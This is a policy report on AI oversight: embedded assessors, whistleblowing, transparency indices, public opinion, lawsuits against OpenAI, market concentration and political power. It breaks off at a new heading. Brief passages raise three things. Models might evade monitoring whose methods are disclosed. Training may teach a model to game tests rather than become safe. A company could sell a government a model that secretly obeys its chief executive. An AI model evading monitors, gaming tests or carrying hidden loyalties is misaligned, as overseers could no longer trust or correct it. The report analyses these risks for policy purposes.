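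Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an audit would.

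An assessor can refuse payment and still lack independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

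METR's record is better than this suggests. It publicly criticised how Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up of research, even though it depended on the company for access. Still, Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, but banks can't dismiss their examiners. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies shaped the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participants could withdraw quietly, and if companies with worse findings do so, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

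### What whistleblowers can add

An employee may know that a company left a system out of its report or rushed a test, things an assessor might never think to ask about. Employees can also tell a regulator that an internal model exists, so the regulator knows which records to demand.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep those who use it informed about the investigation. However, an engineer outside the safety team who discovers the same danger has only California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, which may not help if the danger breaks no law. Kwon and Casper find no whistleblower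 protections in New York's law. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the AI Act.

Embedded assessors are a poor substitute for these channels. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter anyone who wanted to raise a concern discreetly. The team can ask to speak to more people, but it has to know whom to ask for.

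### The case against wider disclosure

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals learn about its strategy and may speed up their own research. A description of how the company monitors its models could help attackers, and perhaps the models themselves, evade the monitoring.

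Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish summaries and give the details only to regulators or trusted assessors. For instance, a company could announce that the share of computing it uses internally had risen by half without giving the share itself. It could also publish some facts after a delay, once they no longer helped competitors. On security, they argue that disclosing the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour reveals few weaknesses, while the safeguards that catch violations need more secrecy. Auditors already have secure ways of handling such documents. These measures answer much of the objection, although an agency that held every developer's security plans would itself be an attractive target for spies.

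Another objection is that companies will produce a lot of paperwork that gives officials little insight. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company makes an inventory of its internal models, but they don't estimate the amount. They concede that developers may treat a list of required disclosures as the most they need to do. Some of the benchmarks they suggest may also soon be too easy for officials to learn much from the results.

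Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later hold against them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a written record deters a company only if it expects someone to discover the truth. A statement can also match a company's own best estimate and still leave out a great deal, as Anthropic's did when it said it had not sped up its research "by a factor of 2". These problems are a good argument against relying on reports alone, and they support outside inspection.

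### What an inspector still cannot learn

Outsiders will learn little about OpenAI's other training runs from METR's work on one of them, and an assessor who leaves after six weeks won't know what changed afterwards. Companies are also hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods and may need a model's weights to repeat one another's tests. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman added that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it gives it better tools. A test of the model alone could therefore miss what a company's agents can do.

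Longer visits and common standards would help with these problems, but not with one that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) considers more basic. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, but companies rarely make claims precise enough to disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. This conflicts with the confidential channels that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Those channels protect trade secrets and let a regulator learn what the company knows, but they leave few people able to work on questions the company hasn't answered.

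Even full access would not let an assessor establish today whether a model is safe. The assessor might read every transcript from a training run and find that the model behaves better in each month's tests. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made such a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

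## What citizens and users cannot find out

Assessors working inside an AI developer see at least part of its records, but the people who use its products, or whose applications those products help to decide, see much less. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how well it works, how often it fails dangerously and what the company does with their conversations. Someone contesting a decision needs to know that software was involved, what it got wrong and who can correct the mistake. Voters need a rough idea of what the most capable systems can do and whether the government's checks on them work.

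Companies readily publish how capable their products are because that helps sell them. Other information about the products is harder to find, and governments sometimes withhold it too. In August 2026, White House officials went through their framework for evaluating AI models with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but would not release it to the public, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

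### A refused loan

Suppose a freelance designer applies for a loan. The lender uses scoring software from a small firm, and that software relies on a frontier developer's model to read bank statements. The model misclassifies a two-month gap between payments as a loss of income, and the lender refuses the loan.

| What the designer needs to know | Who knows it | What the designer can find out |
|---|---|---|
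| Whether software shaped the decision | The lender | Only what the lender says |
| Which model read the statements | The software firm, perhaps the lender | Usually nothing |
| Whether the model changed recently | The developer | The developer's public change log, but only after identifying the model |
| How often the system refuses people who would have repaid | Nobody exactly | Nothing |

The law gives the designer some help. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, at least on request. But "irregular income" counts as a specific reason, even though it doesn't reveal that a model misread the statements. American job applicants usually get less, because federal law doesn't generally require employers to explain a rejection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest important decisions that software makes alone and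 ask for a human to step in, so the person and the company may disagree about whether an employee really took part in the decision.

The error rate affects whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 8,000 of them would repay it. The system wrongly refuses 5% of those 8,000, which is 400 people, and rightly refuses 1,600 of the other 2,000, so one refusal in five is a mistake. If the loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and an appeal always corrects a mistake but costs $50 in time and paperwork, the average appeal gains $40, which is less than it costs.

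Then the developer updates its model, and the system starts refusing 10% of the people who would repay. Now 800 of 2,400 refusals, or one in three, are mistakes, and the average appeal gains about $67. Applicants should appeal more often, but the refusal letter looks the same as before.

Even the lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid, because it didn't lend to them. It can see only that refusals have risen from 2,000 to 2,400. To measure the error rate, it would have to approve some applicants whom the system rejects and see whether they repay. Until it does, a rule requiring it to publish its error rate would produce only an estimate.

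### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Even if the designer identified the model, its developer might disclose little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main general-purpose models. It is the latest edition and covers models that were current in May 2025.

The index scores companies on 100 items, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 how people use it and with what effects. Two researchers score each item separately, and companies can respond before the scores become final. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe.

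The average score was 40.69. IBM earned 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI earned 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. This range suggests that companies have a good deal of choice over how much they disclose, since IBM could hardly have scored 95 if competition or the law made secrecy unavoidable.

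Buyers can learn much more about models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on release. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a buyer can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

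The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025, but the fall may partly reflect changes in how the researchers scored companies. They made the test harder, introducing 55 new items and leaving only nine unchanged. Only seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Mistral, which didn't submit a report, lost 37 points.

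These changes don't fully explain the fall. Meta did submit a report and still lost 29 points, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, even though its overall score has risen a lot since 2023. So the low level of disclosure in 2025 is better established than the size of the fall.

The index asks developers to name a model's five largest business users and the top five outside products built on it. A small firm's loan software would not make either list, so even a perfect score would not help the designer much. Companies earned only 29% of the available points on this group of questions.

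### What the public and experts expect

Half of American adults now use chatbots, but few expect AI to benefit society. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Public opinion has barely changed since an earlier Pew survey, conducted in 2024. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 17% of the public and 56% of AI experts in that survey expected a positive effect on the country.

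The Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys show that public and expert views of AI differ in more complicated ways than the public simply being more afraid. The surveys compare AI experts with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and with a sample of the US public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts. The public sample consists mostly of people who had taken part in earlier research, and it is weighted to resemble the population.

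The first and last rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. The middle row comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), whose fieldwork ended in June.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
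| Median chance that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public was less hopeful than the experts, but it also thought a major accident or attack much less likely. Both answers make sense if people expect AI to advance slowly, which would limit the benefits as well as the dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an older study which found that American voters considered society-wide risks more likely than experts did. The two studies asked different questions, so this doesn't prove opinion has reversed.

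The 42% is also much higher than Pew's 16%. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, which 31% did, and its sample was probably less interested in forecasting.

Experts' forecasts are an imperfect standard for what the public ought to know. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, while the public predicted 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's prediction and was only 18 minutes short of the experts'.

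None of these questions tests knowledge directly. One Pew result comes closer: 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of a search page. People who can't tell when they are reading AI output will have trouble judging its quality.

Voters also have to judge regulators whose work they rarely see. Pew found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government on AI regulation rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A Republican replaced a Democrat as president during that period, so these answers probably reflect who is in office more than knowledge of how officials test models.

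### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the harm they believe ChatGPT does and over what the company told users about the chatbot's safety. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the attorneys general of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia are Republicans, and Arizona's is not.

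States suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately while it put profit ahead of safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida's suit in June made a similar claim, and the state's Attorney General's Office said that OpenAI had falsely assured users the product was safe.

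OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Fortune notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before that release. The states answer that the current version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

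Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI and three other companies with publishing risk tests when they released their models. OpenAI also disclosed considerably more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, but it did so in an addendum to a technical document, where few parents would look. The word "adequate" is also hard to define, because there is no agreed standard for how much testing a chatbot needs before teenagers use it.

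State attorneys general have a better chance than users of finding out whether OpenAI's assurances are true. In June, they demanded internal documents from the company about the safety of minors and its handling of consumer data, as Miller (2026) reports in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*. A parent who doubts the company's assurances has no comparable way to check them.

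### Information as power

Unequal knowledge can be a form of power, and it can also make markets work badly. A lender that keeps its error rate to itself decides, in effect, which complaints its customers can make. The designer can't choose a lender with fewer wrongful refusals, so lenders have little reason to compete on that. The designer also can't join forces with the other 399 people the system wrongly refused, because none of them knows who the others are.

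Information also tends to go to those who already have bargaining power. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses had an average score more than twice that of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

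Knowledge and power don't always go together. A lender can refuse a loan without understanding the model it uses, and METR learned a great deal about Anthropic without gaining any authority over it. Secrecy mostly makes powerful organisations harder to challenge, so disclosure helps only if someone can act on the information.

One objection to more disclosure is that people rarely read what companies already publish. All 13 companies in the index publish their terms of use, but research cited in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) finds that such agreements bury important details in legal language. More documents could even leave users worse off if a company can later point out that users agreed to the risk.

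But a disclosure can be useful even if only a few people read it. Journalists can publicise it, courts can compare it with internal records, and auditors can check it. An auditor with the lender's files could check thousands of cases for misread bank statements, which the designer could not do alone.

The index team does similar work on a small scale. Its questions led some developers to disclose for the first time how they protect their models from theft. It also tried using an AI agent to search public documents. For five of six companies, the agent missed less information than the researchers did. People still had to discard irrelevant results, but agents may make the work much cheaper. But the team can't force companies to answer, and only seven of the 23 it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports.

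Courts can compel answers, usually after the harm has happened. The outcome of a case can affect many people who never read a disclosure. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of a settlement with nearly every US state, Fortune reports.

Citizens' assemblies can help with questions that more information won't settle. In an assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, question experts and recommend a policy, as one did in Ireland before the 2018 referendum on abortion. Loakman and Lin found a dispute that might suit an assembly. They asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, whether companies should be able to train models on copyrighted work without permission. Support was 31% among practitioners and 4% among the public. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and online posts, so the exact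 figures may not hold more widely. But practitioners benefit from easy access to data, and explaining the technology to the public wouldn't remove that difference in interests.

An assembly depends on what its witnesses are willing to disclose, and a government can ignore its advice. Auditors and journalists also need someone to tell them where to look. If the designer never learns that software read the bank statements, they have no obvious reason to complain. A short notice in the refusal letter naming the software and its supplier would help the designer more than a hundred pages about the model, provided the lender also kept records an auditor could examine.

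## Why AI development concentrates in a few firms

The software firm behind the designer's loan refusal used a frontier developer's model because it could not afford to build its own. A developer must spend a great deal before it earns any revenue, and a developer with more customers can spread that cost more widely. Large firms also benefit from the scarcity of chips, data about their users, the cost of switching suppliers and ownership of several parts of the supply chain.

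### The advantage of size

The average cost of answering a query is F/q + c, where q is the number of queries and c is the cost of answering one more. F is the fixed cost, mainly research and training, which stays the same however many people use the model. Suppose F is $5 billion and c is $0.001. A developer that answers a trillion queries has an average cost of $0.006, compared with $0.051 for one that answers a hundred billion. Even if its model is just as good, the smaller developer must charge more than eight times as much per query to break even.

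Leading developers' spending has risen very fast. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went on answering customers' queries rather than developing models, but few newcomers could raise even the rest.

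Firms with enough money to buy AI chips may still be unable to get them. Epoch AI reports that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. Making their own is also hard. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

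Companies with many users collect more data. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a feedback loop in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). Data improves a service, the better service attracts users, and those users generate more data.

Switching costs help AI firms keep their users. A closed model can tie a business to its vendor's infrastructure, and AI agents may tie it more closely because they connect to many of its other tools. If moving to a new supplier costs a firm $300,000 and saves it $100,000 a year, the move takes three years to pay off, and few firms can predict which AI supplier will be best by then.

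The advantage of size shrinks if developers spend less on training and more on each answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, shift costs towards answering, and the Financial Stability Board thought they might attract new competitors. Suppose the training cost F falls to $1 billion and the cost per answer c rises to $0.005. The larger developer's average cost is still $0.006, but the smaller one's drops from $0.051 to $0.015. However, the Board warned that few companies might have the skills and infrastructure to run such models at scale. Anthropic's spending since then gives little sign that competing at the frontier has become cheap.

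### One firm in several layers

Large technology companies increasingly work in several of the five layers that Gambacorta and Shreeti describe. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service, collects data through its own products, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its office software.

The Financial Stability Board reports that such companies bundle their services and may set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using competitors' technology. Some offer models that run best on their own infrastructure, and some cloud companies have secured their own energy supplies. Customers get a fast and convenient product but find it harder to switch providers.

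A company that supplies its rivals can also set prices they can't match without losing money. Suppose a cloud company spends $0.0006 on the computing for one query, charges outside developers $0.001 for it, and sells answers from its own model at $0.0009. It makes $0.0003 on each answer, while a rival that buys its computing and matches its price loses $0.0001, even before training costs. But the cloud company would have earned $0.0004 by selling computing to the rival that served the customer, so undercutting the rival makes sense only if the company can raise prices later or profit from the customer in other ways.

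Some cloud companies have invested in leading developers instead of relying only on their own models. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the junior partners in coalitions with Microsoft and Amazon respectively. This probably overstates the developers' weakness, since AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, which is also critical of the cloud companies, finds that these partnerships are moving from exclusivity towards mutual dependence.

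### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. US authorities' 2023 guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

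The result depends on what counts as the market, and the available figures for AI use very different definitions. In the table, the chip estimate is from Epoch AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave the first cloud figure at an event that Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* reports. The British figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises. The last row is from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

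| Layer | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Broadcom shipped chips equal to 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Google's own type of AI chip, the TPU |
| Cloud | The top three companies have two-thirds | December 2025 | US cloud computing capacity |
| Cloud | The top three have about three-quarters | 2024 | Cloud use by UK financial firms |
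| Models | The top three have 44%, up from 18% in 2022 | 2024 | Model providers that UK financial firms named |
| Models | Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice OpenAI's figure for late March | August 2026 | Text that models process for other companies' software |

American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) calls Nvidia's position a "quasi-monopoly", and the Financial Stability Board considers specialised chips the most concentrated layer. The chip figure isn't a market share, but it shows why market shares can mislead, since a count of graphics processing units alone would leave out Google's chips, which have a different design and are a growing alternative.

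The British cloud market is highly concentrated however the three firms divide their combined 75% share, because an equal split gives an index of 1,875 and any other split gives a higher one. For models, a combined share of 44% is compatible with an index from about 650 to 1,900. The survey therefore shows that concentration among model providers rose quickly, but it doesn't establish that concentration was high, and it covers only one industry.

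Cloutier and colleagues refer to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", yet their figures for Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, suggest that other providers process a lot of text. Comparing those figures with OpenAI's overstates Fireworks' relative size, because the OpenAI figure is months older and excludes ChatGPT. Two firms can still earn most of a market's revenue without processing most of its text, because customers pay more for the best models.

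### What spreads beyond the leaders

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

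How fast prices fall depends on the test used to measure AI performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that part of the decline may also be a subsidy, because investors are covering some companies' losses. In that case, prices could rise if investors stopped doing so.

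Cheaper answers do not by themselves help small developers, because these prices mostly reflect the cost of running a model (c in the formula). If c fell 13-fold from $0.001 while F stayed at $5 billion, the larger developer's average cost would be about $0.0051 and the smaller one's about $0.0501. The smaller developer would need to charge almost ten times as much to cover its costs. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too.

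But leading developers can't charge a premium for long. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, possibly because competitors catch up. At that rate, an answer that sells for $0.02 today would sell for $0.0068 in three months and $0.0023 in six. A developer therefore has to recover most of its training costs within months and then pay for the next model. This prevents any one model from dominating for long, but it limits competition to firms that can keep spending.

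Open-weight models let other firms avoid the race. A company that downloads one pays none of F and needs only its own computers or a host such as Fireworks to run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

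Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months in September. It used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to calculate that closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open model can do one of about seven hours. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. Both estimates compare released models, so the gap between open models and the leaders' best internal models is wider.

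Concentration is strongest at the frontier, where a few developers have the best models and a few companies supply the chips and data centres behind them. Any particular capability soon spreads to other developers, so a hospital satisfied with how well today's models handle medication lists will probably have many models to choose from next year. But a government that wants the best available model for finding flaws in its software will still have very few suppliers. Those few firms may also gain political influence from their position.

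### Whether a bust would make the largest firms larger

AI companies have invested on the assumption that demand will keep growing. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that if it doesn't, a bust like the railroads' could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Share prices swung sharply in November 2026, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reported that economists disagreed about how much damage a bust would do.

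History partly supports the argument. Kshirsagar recounts that America's railroads consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Telephone and internet companies also consolidated after the dot-com crash. The public still benefited, because the tracks and cables lasted for decades and their owners could not capture all the gains. For example, railroads charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the extra income.

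Kshirsagar doubts that the public would do as well after an AI bust. Cloud companies can see which applications are used most and launch competitors, whereas railroads could not tell which farms were most profitable and rarely went into farming. AI chips also become outdated in one to three years, so newcomers could not build a business on a bankrupt firm's hardware. Kshirsagar thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough cash to keep replacing their chips.

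This case has weaknesses. The price of a given AI capability is falling 13-fold a year, which would be unlikely if infrastructure owners could keep most of the gains from AI, unless subsidies explain much of the fall. Old chips may also be good enough to run efficient open-weight models, and Kshirsagar accepts that better software could weaken the largest firms' hardware advantage.

Wheeler's prediction also depends on who runs out of money. Character.AI, which went bankrupt in October 2026, fits the prediction well. The chatbot company had 12 million active users but could not sustain the cost of serving them, which *The Week AI Blinked?* (Dayen, 2026) calls exorbitant. The AI Now Institute points out that the big cloud companies have enough money to absorb short-term losses on AI.

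But the largest firms are also taking risks. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Big Tech's revenues had long paid for most AI infrastructure, but the industry was relying increasingly on complex and opaque finance. According to EconoFact, the companies that got into trouble in past booms were those that had overinvested.

It is harder to say whether the leading model developers would be acquisition targets in a bust. In June, Fortune (2026) described the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic as comparatively modest, which would make them possible targets. By August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, well over the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on computing. A bust could cut that revenue sharply, but Anthropic would not enter it as a struggling start-up.

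Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted instead that a bust would weaken American technology companies and help China. It relied partly on the claim that models had stopped improving much, which later progress has disproved. Wheeler's argument is more convincing, at least for small application companies and cloud firms that have borrowed heavily. It is less certain that the technology giants could take over a leading developer.

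### Remedies and their risks

Policies that weaken the largest firms may also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. New capabilities are therefore likely to spread widely whatever governments do about competition, but some policies would spread them faster than others.

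Merger control adds little to this danger, because the same developers still decide who can use their models. Merger control matters most in a bust, when authorities may have to choose between allowing a merger and letting a firm close. In the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the concentration index is 3,000. If the smallest firm is about to fail and the largest buys it, the index rises to 3,800. If the firm with 20 per cent buys it instead, the index rises to 3,400. If it closes and its customers spread among the other three in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580. An authority that blocked every merger could therefore end up with a more concentrated market than one that let the two smallest firms combine.

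In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma calls for authorities to act before a bust and opposes government stakes in AI companies, arguing that they would weaken market discipline and inflate the bubble. But merger control can't create rivals, and companies can sometimes get what they want without a merger, as Google did in 2024 when it hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

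Interoperability rules would make it easier to move data, applications and agents from one supplier to another. If they cut the switching cost in the earlier example from $300,000 to $50,000, the move would pay off in six months instead of three years. Suppliers could still screen their customers and ban those who misuse a model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will decide whether established giants or new companies build the most important applications. But the rules would have to last. Brookings' *Governing the AI Transition* notes that Google and Facebook used open standards to grow and then built closed systems.

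Public computing could reduce the cost of training for researchers and small firms, which interoperability does not. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn data centres left idle by a bust into a public cloud. It also proposes utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. The government could check what users of a public cloud were doing, but the cloud would be expensive to maintain. If chips last three years, the government would have to replace a third of them every year, although the buildings and power connections would last much longer.

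Open-weight models widen access the most because anyone can use them without a supplier's permission, but they are also the hardest to withdraw if they prove dangerous. They depend on a developer willing to pay for training and then give the model away. Amazon can do this partly because it earns money from customers who run models in its cloud. Open weights may therefore reduce concentration among model developers but not among cloud companies.

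Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have left Chinese models available to the rest of the world. A narrower rule could delay the release of only those models that testing shows have dangerous skills, but the coding skill that businesses most want also helps attackers break into their systems.

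## How control of AI could become political power

A company can dominate a market without having any say over laws, police or elections. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, but it has no authority over courts. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can turn one kind into another, as a businessman does by backing a politician, but this is often difficult, and a powerful FBI official may never become rich or famous.

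Control of AI could make it easier to gain political power. AI companies can spend their profits on politics, and governments may come to depend on these companies for defence. Rulers can use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and they have less reason to listen to citizens once machines do most of the work.

### Election spending and lobbying

In the United States, groups called super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. It started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the group had spent $28.4 million and had just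 over $20 million left. These sums add up to only about half of the launch figure. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

The spending achieved little. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Another $200,000 went to a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Groups that favour regulation also raised millions. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53. Hashim and Irwin wrote before the November elections, and they are not neutral observers, since their newsletter takes some credit for the staff protests. But their figures show that AI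 money is funding both sides of the debate over regulation.

Future spending could be far larger. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) describes a chart by the financier Steven Rattner that compares this with the $432 billion owned by the poorest third of American households combined. A thousandth of the founders' and employees' stakes would be $433 million, or 15 times what Leading the Future had spent. But these people don't vote or donate as a bloc, and some employees of AI companies have donated to the safety groups.

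Companies also lobby officials directly, and the results are harder to trace than election spending. In September, technology executives signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits over lunch with the president. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. This arrangement suited the companies, which only later agreed to hire outside auditors. But the administration had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so it may have wanted much the same arrangement without being lobbied.

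### A supplier the state cannot replace

A company has more direct leverage over a government that can't do without its product. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Models can already find many flaws in important software, so developers need models to find and fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. Defending against fraud, propaganda and armed drones may come to require AI too.

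For now, a government can choose between suppliers, because the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another. Cotra expects this to change if AI greatly accelerates AI research, since the same gap in time would then mean a larger gap in capability. A three-month lead makes a company about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

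The police and the armed forces might then have to rely on a single company, even for protection against that company's own models. The company could sell them a model that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra doesn't say how likely this is. The argument depends on very fast progress and on one company pulling ahead at the right moment. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead is as large as a six-month lead used to be, but that is still far too small to overpower a state.

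### Orders that nobody can refuse

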